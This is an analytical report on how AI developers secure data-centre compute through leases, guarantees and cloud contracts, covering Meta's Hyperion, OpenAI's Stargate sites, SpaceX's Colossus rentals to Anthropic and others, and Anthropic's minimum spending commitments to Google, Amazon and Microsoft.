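The September total includes the July leases, which commit Meta for 18 to 20 years, but only Hyperion's first four years, which make up about 3 per cent of it. If Meta stayed at Hyperion for all 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion, five times the amount it now reports. The total also leaves out the residual value guarantees. For campuses built on the Hyperion model, it therefore understates what Meta is likely to spend if its AI plans go well, and what it could owe if they go badly.

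Meta also had $454.5 billion of purchase commitments that it could not cancel, including cloud capacity, electricity and hardware. That total excludes a conditional promise to buy up to $14.7 billion more cloud capacity, almost certainly from Nebius. By comparison, Meta's long-term debt was about $80.9 billion.

### What Blue Owl could do against Meta's wishes

Blue Owl can probably do very little until Meta's first leases end in 2033. Meta will have the right to use every building, so the venture cannot bring in another tenant. If the venture sold a building, the buyer would normally have to honour Meta's lease. The venture might be able to replace Meta as property manager, depending on a contract that neither company has published. A new manager would run the power and cooling, which could give Blue Owl some leverage in a dispute, but Meta would still own the machines and decide what ran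 on them.

Blue Owl could refuse to pay for anything beyond the agreed campus, but Meta could easily fund an expansion from other sources. A serious default by Meta would give the venture stronger rights, but Meta is very profitable and would have little reason to stop paying for a site full of its own chips.

Blue Owl gains real power over a building when Meta gives it up. It could then lease the building to one of Meta's competitors, even if Meta still occupied the one next door, or sell it to a company Meta didn't want as a neighbour. Meta may have negotiated some protection, such as a right to make the first offer. But Meta leaves the venture out of its accounts on the grounds that it does not direct these decisions, and a veto over new tenants or sales would have undermined that argument.

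## Stargate: an announced joint venture replaced by leases

Stargate began as a plan for OpenAI to own a share of its data centres. On 21 January 2025, at the White House, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, announced a company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI data centres in the United States. It would spend the first $100 billion almost immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations. Gerut (2025), in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*, reported that SoftBank's chief executive would also be Stargate's chairman. Part of the first $100 billion was to be debt, which SoftBank would raise, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?*

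The announcement did not say how much each partner would contribute. Press reports gave about $19 billion each for SoftBank and OpenAI and about $7 billion each for Oracle and MGX, or $52 billion in total. Introl's *What $500 billion in AI infrastructure actually looks like*, a vendor's blog post, gives SoftBank and OpenAI 40 per cent each, but $19 billion is only 37 per cent of $52 billion, so some of the reported figures must be wrong or rounded. OpenAI's $19 billion was more than its entire reported cloud bill for 2025, and the company was losing money, so it would have needed other investors' cash to pay for its stake.

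Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in mid-2024, before the venture was announced. Oracle was already working with OpenAI there, and the two companies went on to build most of what people now call Stargate without the joint venture.

### A company without staff

In June 2025 Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told analysts that Stargate was "not formed yet". heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the venture had signed no contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

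By September the partners were using the name differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI and Oracle, SoftBank (2025) announced five more sites, of which Oracle would develop three and SoftBank two. It called Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which already suggests a programme that belongs to OpenAI, with different partners at different sites, rather than a company the partners own together.

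The Information reported in February 2026 that Stargate had no staff and was not developing any data centres. People in the industry, including some at OpenAI, had been joking that it was a "vibe" more than a plan. According to The Decoder's summary of the reporting, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, the three partners argued over their responsibilities and the venture's structure. OpenAI then tried to build data centres by itself, but lenders would not lend billions of dollars to a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

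Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which draws on a Financial Times report, says that the partners spent months disagreeing over who would have the final say at the planned sites. The original division of roles probably made this dispute worse, because SoftBank would have had to answer to lenders for data centres that OpenAI ran, and OpenAI would have depended on SoftBank's borrowing for every expansion.

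The Financial Times concluded that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture. OpenAI now describes Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy". It includes under that name a campus in Abu Dhabi and two gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, which was never a partner in the venture.

### Who holds what at Abilene

Abilene is the largest Stargate site in operation, and at least four groups of companies have a role there.

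| Layer | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium, a Texas energy and data centre company | Provides the site |
| Buildings | A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Owns the buildings, which Crusoe develops, and collects rent |
| Chips and cloud service | Oracle | Rents the buildings, supplies the chips and runs the service |
| Use | OpenAI | Pays Oracle for the capacity |

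The landowner's name comes from gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene*, a weaker source than the others. Crusoe, a developer that began by powering bitcoin mines with waste gas, announced in May 2025 that its venture with the two investment firms had raised $15 billion in debt and equity. Blue Owl has therefore invested in the buildings at both Abilene and Meta's Hyperion. Meta rents Hyperion for its own use, whereas Oracle rents Abilene and has to collect payment from OpenAI, which uses it.

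Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips. Epoch counts whoever controls the chips as their owner, so Oracle may be leasing some of them. Either way, Oracle takes the main risk between the landlord and the user. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would presumably still owe rent on eight buildings and would need new customers for about 400,000 chips. Oracle also runs the cloud service OpenAI uses to reach the chips, so it could cut OpenAI off much faster than Crusoe or Lancium could.

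Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts and just over a million H100-equivalents. Oracle gave no date for them, so Epoch inferred one from how long an earlier building took. The whole campus uses about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other non-computing equipment.

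At the end of 2025, nearly a year after the White House announcement, only two buildings were operating. They held about 255,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using. Even so, OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene.

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to about 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan in March 2026. More grid power would not have been available until at least 2027, according to gentic.news. OpenAI could withdraw because it had not yet committed to the extra buildings. The developer quickly found another tenant in Microsoft, which took the neighbouring 900 megawatts.

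### More than $300 billion for Oracle

In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of further capacity with Oracle. The companies valued the deal at more than $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026. The payments should start lower and rise as Oracle finishes more sites.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI and Oracle share both the extra cost of delays and overruns and any savings. OpenAI therefore bears part of the construction risk on sites where it is only a customer. A cloud provider would normally carry that risk and charge for it, but Oracle may have been unwilling to do so on a contract this large with a customer whose credit was so weak.

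Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites. The capacities below are Epoch's April projections for total power, including cooling.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner, according to Epoch | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW |
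| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW |

Oracle's five sites account for about 8.1 gigawatts, or more than four-fifths of the total. Epoch judges that OpenAI does not own the chips at any of the seven sites, although newer evidence from Milam County suggests that it does own chips there.

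### The compromise in Milam County

SoftBank and OpenAI settled their dispute by dividing the rights instead of sharing them. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy owns and develops the Milam County site, while OpenAI controls the design and has signed a long lease. OpenAI (2026) announced the 1.2-gigawatt lease on 9 January. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy at the same time.

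Tom's Hardware says OpenAI will operate the site, but OpenAI announced that SB Energy will. Both may be right, if SB Energy will run the building and OpenAI will run the machines.

SB Energy builds everything up to the racks, and its customers supply the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the company's November share-sale filing. This conflicts with Epoch's view that SoftBank will own the chips at Milam. The filing is newer and comes from the landlord, so it is probably more reliable, though another SoftBank company could buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI.

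OpenAI may put some of its own chips at Milam. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported in early December that OpenAI was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of its custom Jalapeño chips in a data centre it will lease from SB Energy. Milam is the likely location because OpenAI's other SB Energy campus, in Ohio, is limited to Nvidia hardware. The chips would use about 40 per cent of the 753 megawatts that Milam will have for computing equipment.

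SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants for becoming its anchor tenant. They were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on the rent, so in effect it is paying part of OpenAI's rent with its own shares. OpenAI can exercise them in stages after SB Energy goes public, as the company's market value passes set levels, according to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. OpenAI should own less than 10 per cent of SB Energy after the listing, so it would benefit if the company does well but have little influence over it.

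### Ports-Pike

The lease that OpenAI signed in August 2026 is far larger. OpenAI will rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years at the Ports-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI will start paying for each part of the capacity only when that part is ready. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

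There are 17 leases, apparently one for each planned building. SB Energy estimates that its data centre contracts are worth about $430 billion, nearly all of it from OpenAI. Spread over 20 years, that is about $21 billion a year, mostly for buildings and power equipment. The chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars more, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI has not said who will buy the chips.

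#### What Nvidia has promised

SB Energy would have struggled to borrow enough on OpenAI's promise alone, so Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. The guarantee covers land, power and buildings. Nvidia's payments are capped at $105 billion, according to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia also has an option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts (Nvidia, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines.

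This is a residual value guarantee, like Meta's at Hyperion. Meta may have to pay if it chooses to leave after four years, whereas Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, or fails to pay the rent. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*, Nvidia could then take over the lease, ask SB Energy to find a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while covering some of the project's costs. It would then owe the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new lease or sale brought in.

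OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payments, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Nvidia's obligations begin only when a building is ready for service. They end after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a good credit rating.

Nvidia's cap looks high compared with the cost of the buildings. SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on data centres with 8.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, or almost $20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $84 billion, a fifth less than the cap. Interest during construction could explain the difference. The guarantee at Hyperion also started slightly above the debt.

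Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). Fortune connected the cut to investors' worries about circular financing, but the smaller guarantee also covers only about half the campus. On the same terms, a guarantee for all 8 gigawatts would come to $198 billion. If the original figure was for the whole campus, most of the reduction came from covering fewer buildings.

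In return, Nvidia gets a site that can use only its hardware. The computing equipment for 4.25 gigawatts would cost well over $100 billion, and OpenAI would probably replace it several times during a 20-year lease. Nvidia might therefore earn more from the first set of chips alone than it would lose in a moderately bad default. A severe slump would be much worse for Nvidia because, like Google with its TPU sites, it would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

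Nvidia has also agreed to invest $3.0 billion in SB Energy through two deals tied to the latter's planned stock market listing. The listing has been delayed, and in October The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that it might not happen until 2027.

#### Federal land and federal power

Part of the campus is on land that the US Department of Energy controls, at a former uranium enrichment plant, and the rest is on private land. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes a federal permit record that covers two data centre buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land next to the federal site, so the first buildings may not need to lease land from the government.

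The government's role in supplying power could matter more. The campus needs new power plants beyond its first 800 megawatts. The plan includes 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, which the US government will own, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). A SoftBank affiliate is developing the plants, and Japan is funding them under a trade deal, as The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* reported. SB Energy does not expect to own or operate them. If this goes ahead, the data centre's landlord will depend on the government for most of its electricity.

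Little of this exists yet. SB Energy's November filing listed Ports-Pike as contracted but not under construction. That month, Pike County (2026) was still asking for public comments on proposed terms that would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for payments totalling about $1.5 billion. SB Energy, which has never run a data centre, had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September and plans to spend $176 billion over roughly six years.

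### Norway and Britain

OpenAI also pulled back from two European projects. It paused the British one in April 2026, citing high energy costs and restrictive regulation. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told the Financial Times that the only thing to have changed since the original commitments was "the financing environment for OpenAI". Each side had reasons to blame the other, so neither account is conclusive, but OpenAI's retreat from several sites at about that time gives some support to the minister's account.

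In Narvik, Norway, Microsoft took over the lease that OpenAI had been expected to sign. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* describes the site as dropped entirely, but according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI will rent capacity there from Microsoft instead of directly from Nscale, the site's British developer. OpenAI could end up using much the same machines with less control over them. One person told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy".

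### What OpenAI gained and lost

Leasing saved OpenAI a lot of capital. At about $41 billion per gigawatt, Stargate's first $100 billion would have paid for roughly 2.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI would have put in $19 billion for a minority stake. By April 2026, before the Ohio lease, OpenAI said it had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States. It has invested $500 million in SB Energy and received warrants worth several times as much. OpenAI could also change its plans more easily than an owner could, at least before it signed the leases.

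The long contracts reduce that freedom. Meta can leave Hyperion after four years if it is willing to pay under its guarantee, while OpenAI's Ohio leases run for 20 years. A tenant also can't sell the building or borrow against it to raise cash. When the leases end, the owners keep whatever the sites are worth, and OpenAI shares in that value only through its small interest in SB Energy.

How much control OpenAI gave up depends on the site. Under the 2025 plan, OpenAI would have run Stargate's operations. At Abilene, Oracle runs the cloud service. In Milam County, OpenAI keeps control of the design and can probably choose its own chips. In Ohio, it has accepted Nvidia's hardware for the whole campus, although it is developing a chip, Jalapeño, that could compete with Nvidia's. That concession may prove expensive if Jalapeño works well.

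### A failed venture, or capacity without the capital

Stargate failed as a joint venture and never became a working company. Lenders refused to finance OpenAI's own sites, and it then turned to leasing. OpenAI missed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025, and it bought more capacity from Amazon, Google and others. Some partners felt "let down and misled", according to a person familiar with Microsoft's decision in Norway.

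OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said that the company deliberately works with partners to protect its balance sheet. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that financing arrangements can change as long as capacity arrives on time. The reported sequence of events makes it doubtful that leasing was the plan from the start. But the argument is a fair defence of the result, since OpenAI wanted compute and the joint venture was only one way to pay for it.

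OpenAI has signed contracts much faster than the data centres have been built. When it announced in April that it had passed 10 gigawatts, Abilene had only about 0.3 gigawatts running, according to the corrected version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). By November Abilene had probably reached its full 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch found no capacity running at Shackelford or Milam in July, and SB Energy still had no working data centre on 19 November. Some of the 10 gigawatts is at other companies' sites, such as Amazon's, so Abilene alone understates what OpenAI has received. Most of the new capacity at the Stargate sites still depends on whether Oracle, SB Energy and the other developers can finance and finish them.

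## SpaceX's Colossus: an AI developer renting to its competitors

While OpenAI was leasing its data centres, Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, built its own. It put the first, Colossus, in an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had a cluster of chips running after 122 days. Colossus II took 91 days to reach the same stage. It consists of data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by mid-2026 it had 1.4 gigawatts of compute, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

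Nearly all the compute xAI used was at these sites, so the same company ran and used the machines until May 2026, when SpaceX started renting them to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

### Who holds the chips

xAI could not pay for Colossus out of its earnings. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its share sale, reports that the AI business spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion. Some of xAI's debt carried interest of 12.5 per cent.

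Part of the money came from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a friend of Musk's and a SpaceX director. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) describes three agreements between October 2025 and April 2026 in which an xAI subsidiary sold chips to Valor's investment vehicles and leased them back. The subsidiary owes close to $20 billion over the life of the leases, and SpaceX guarantees the payments.

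Accounting rules treat a deal of this kind as a sale only if the buyer gets control of the asset. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that the xAI subsidiary kept control of the chips, so SpaceX reports the arrangement as a loan, with about $9 billion owed to Valor. Roytburg infers that SpaceX wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet and that PwC refused. SpaceX did not respond to her questions. By contrast, Meta left the Hyperion venture out of its accounts. PwC's conclusion also explains how SpaceX can say that it "owns and operates" Colossus although Valor has bought some of the chips.

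Two governance experts criticised the leases. Robert Willens of Columbia Business School pointed out that SpaceX promises in its prospectus that its dealings with Tesla are on normal commercial terms, but makes no such promise about Valor. That doesn't prove Valor was overpaid, since a borrower already paying 12.5 per cent would have had to offer any investor a high return.

The merger gave the AI business a much stronger guarantor. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet division, had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and SpaceX expected to raise about $74 billion by selling shares in June 2026, partly for AI compute. Musk controlled both companies before the merger and remained in charge after it. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82 per cent of the votes after the share sale.

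### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic first announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June, the contracts covered about 325,000 chips at both sites.

The exit terms also changed. Under the terms in SpaceX's original prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either side could leave at any time on 90 days' notice. The June version allowed notice only after an initial three months. In late September, 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* relayed a Reuters report that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the agreement's total at up to $84.5 billion. A month later, Anthropic published a much higher figure. The October terms below come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings.

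| Terms as filed in | Monthly fee at full delivery | Headline total | Earliest notice | Firm commitment (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | Immediately | at most $3.75 billion |
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | August 2026 | at most $7.5 billion |
| October 2026 | about $3.1 billion | up to $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 | about $17 billion from December |

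Under the June terms, Anthropic had to stay for three months and then give 90 days' notice, so it was committed for about six months. Six payments of $1.25 billion come to $7.5 billion, or 17 per cent of the headline total. The actual commitment was smaller because Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June, at a rate SpaceX did not disclose.

The October terms are harder to value. There are two agreements, one with a non-cancellable period ending in January 2027 and the other in March. Neither company has published the exact dates or how the $3.1 billion is divided. Suppose the division is equal and both periods end in the middle of the month. Counting from December, when Anthropic expected to have all the capacity, it would owe four and a half months of payments under one agreement and six and a half under the other:

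(4.5 + 6.5) × $1.55 billion ≈ $17 billion

Other assumptions give between $12 billion and $22 billion. Anthropic's firm commitment has therefore more than doubled since June but is still a small part of the $120.5 billion headline total. Both companies would have to leave the contracts running until well into 2029 to reach that total.

### Google and Reflection AI

SpaceX signed two more tenants in June. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. The payments would total $30.4 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it was more than a month late, Google could end the agreement or take fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee. After 31 December, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

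Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip, while Anthropic's June terms came to about $3,800. The most likely reason is that Google gets newer chips. Colossus 1 includes many H100s and H200s, which are much slower than Nvidia's latest models.

Reflection AI, a start-up that develops openly available models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion in total, for GB300 chips at Colossus II. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, also invested about $800 million in Reflection (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

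In June the three contracts had a combined headline value of about $82 billion, of which only $13.9 billion was firmly committed: $7.5 billion from Anthropic, $5.5 billion from Google for six months at full price, and $0.9 billion from Reflection for six months.

SpaceX's own figure is almost the same. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its new cloud agreements. It did not explain the calculation, and the Anthropic terms may already have changed by then, but the close match suggests that SpaceX counted only payments its customers could not cancel. (Cape Fear Advisors calculated about $9 billion for Google and Anthropic, because it left out Anthropic's initial three months.)

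In April, SpaceX had also agreed to supply chips to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, in exchange for an option to acquire it. SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had given up the option. It later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

In its prospectus, SpaceX explained the Anthropic deal to investors as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The company said it had enough compute left for its own models and was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

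In June, Bloomberg reported a less flattering reason for the rental. According to the summary in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok because signals took too long to travel between the site and two other campuses more than ten miles away, its network equipment was ageing, and it contained several generations of chips.

The two explanations are compatible, because a site that SpaceX struggled to use would have had spare capacity. These problems also matter less to Anthropic, which planned to use the site mainly for inference, or running finished models to answer users. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections or older chips delay the whole run. For inference, a small group of chips can handle each request without waiting for the rest of the site.

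Bloomberg's account weakens part of what SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's staff had asked whether SpaceX should file the Anthropic contracts, which companies must do if their business is "substantially dependent" on a contract. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it was not dependent on them. It said it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if Anthropic left, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The argument about other customers was reasonable during a chip shortage, but if Bloomberg is right, SpaceX would have found it hard to train Grok on Colossus 1.

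Now that SpaceX rents chips to competitors, it gives up potential rental income on the chips it keeps for itself. At Google's price, 10,000 chips that a Grok team leaves idle for a month could have earned $84 million. *Sell compute because we can't compete* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk sidelined Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, and told engineers in November that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence. Musk warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI.

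### A third of SpaceX's revenue

SpaceX earned 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion, from a customer it calls "Customer B". Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer, and SpaceX's AI business made its first profit.

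Neither company has confirmed this, but their accounts support it. Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter. In the second quarter, Customer B accounted for 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $1.5 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion.

The share should keep rising. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion a quarter, Google $2.8 billion and Reflection $0.45 billion. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at roughly $9 billion, Anthropic would provide more than 40 per cent of SpaceX's revenue and the three tenants together nearly 60 per cent. SpaceX's claim that it does not depend on the Anthropic contracts would then be much harder to defend, particularly since SpaceX can no longer give notice before 2027.

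### If either side leaves

Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back if supplies became very tight. In posts quoted by Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he called the deal a "180-day lease" and said SpaceX had not made a multi-year commitment to rent out Colossus.

That would be the worst time for Anthropic to lose SpaceX's compute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half its total spending on compute and infrastructure. It says short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its longer contracts, so SpaceX probably supplies a smaller share of its computing power than of its spending. Losing that capacity would still force Anthropic to limit how much customers could use Claude or to take chips away from research.

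Moving the software would be fairly easy, since Anthropic keeps its models and data and other companies also rent out Nvidia chips. Finding enough chips would be much harder. SpaceX says a new 100-megawatt data centre usually takes about two years to bring online. A supplier with a finished site could move faster, but in late 2026 most had already promised their capacity. Anthropic has ordered a great deal of capacity from other suppliers, though some of it depends on their finding money, buildings or permits. Anthropic could lose SpaceX's capacity by the end of June, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that it expects to make nearly all its payments after September 2027 for the conditional or cancellable capacity it has ordered elsewhere.

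SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month in revenue if Anthropic left. It would still owe Valor its lease payments and have to maintain the sites, so the AI business could quickly start losing money again. SpaceX signed Google and Reflection within two months of signing Anthropic, which is good evidence that it can attract tenants when chips are scarce. But together they pay about a third of what Anthropic will pay at full delivery, and only a handful of companies could take over a contract of that size. SpaceX would probably have to split the capacity among several tenants, with some of it idle until they signed.

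SpaceX is also more likely to lose its tenant than one would expect given the shortage. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first. This inference is sensible because SpaceX is expensive and easy to leave.

Both companies have the same right to leave, but its value to each depends on the market. If rental prices rose by 20 per cent in the spring of 2027, SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic paid about $620 million more a month, and Anthropic would probably pay most of it. If prices fell by 20 per cent, Anthropic could demand a similar discount. From early 2027, then, either company can rely on the agreed price for only about three months ahead.

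SpaceX can survive a bad market better than most neoclouds because it has Starlink and its launch business. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend entirely on AI data centres. If that continues, SpaceX will have fewer competitors in renting out compute, and Anthropic will have fewer suppliers to choose from.

### Conditions on use

In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the Anthropic contracts without mentioning any conditions on what Anthropic may do with the chips. According to the prospectus, Anthropic keeps its models and data, and SpaceX can take capacity back for its own work if needed. The contracts are not public because SpaceX concluded that it did not have to file them, though the SEC may not agree. The contracts very likely contain the usual clauses against illegal use and cyberattacks.

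SpaceX has little need for special conditions, because once the initial periods end, it can give notice without proving that Anthropic has done anything wrong. It told the SEC that either side could do this "without adverse contractual consequences". If Musk disliked a model that Anthropic was running at Colossus, or wanted to slow a competitor down, he could have SpaceX end the contracts, and SpaceX's other shareholders do not have the votes to stop him. Anthropic's protection is that SpaceX would give up $3.1 billion a month by ending them.

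## Anthropic: a developer that secures compute by contract

Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft bind it until 2033 or later. It has also promised money to neoclouds, landlords and companies that lease chips. Because Anthropic owns little of the hardware that runs Claude, these contracts largely determine how much compute it will have, and what it must pay if it needs less.

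Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment to its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that most of this is for compute and supporting infrastructure. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

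The payments therefore get much larger after the first year. If the $451.6 billion includes the first $70.7 billion, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

Much lower totals circulated in October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave $542 billion to $567 billion, and *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave as much as $750 billion on the same day. Anthropic had left the totals blank in the table of commitments in the first public version of its S-1, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and made different choices about what to include.

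The $900.9 billion total is probably incomplete. Anthropic's table leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, because the price depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and on other conditions. Including it would bring the total above $1 trillion.

### Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

About 31 per cent of the obligations are minimum payments to three cloud companies. The amounts and dates below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and most of the exit terms come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

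| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| When Anthropic can end it | Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right | Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right | Microsoft breaches the contract; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

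These are take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic owes the minimum "regardless of actual usage", and under the Google and Amazon contracts it has to make up any difference:

Shortfall owed = max(0, minimum − actual spending)

The table applies this to the Google contract, using invented spending figures. It assumes Google compares spending with the minimum once, in July 2033, and leaves out some adjustments and exceptions that the contract allows.

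| Illustrative spending with Google | Shortfall owed | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | max(0, 121.3 − 130) = 0 | $130 billion |
| $100 billion | max(0, 121.3 − 100) = $21.3 billion | $121.3 billion |
| $60 billion | max(0, 121.3 − 60) = $61.3 billion | $121.3 billion |

In the last case, Anthropic would pay about twice the normal price for the compute it used.

Each supplier has its own minimum, so extra spending with one does not reduce what Anthropic owes another. Suppose Anthropic needs $30 billion of compute in a year and has promised $15 billion each to two suppliers. One of them brings out a better chip, so Anthropic buys $20 billion of compute there and uses only $10 billion at the other. It still has to pay the second supplier $15 billion, so its bill rises to $35 billion. The move makes sense only if the better chip is worth more than the extra $5 billion.

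Anthropic can't get out of its commitments because demand falls or another provider offers a lower price. Late delivery might release it, at least from its commitment to Microsoft, which told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. That exit is of little use during a shortage, when Anthropic would rather get the chips late than lose them, but it could become useful if demand weakened before Microsoft finished delivering.

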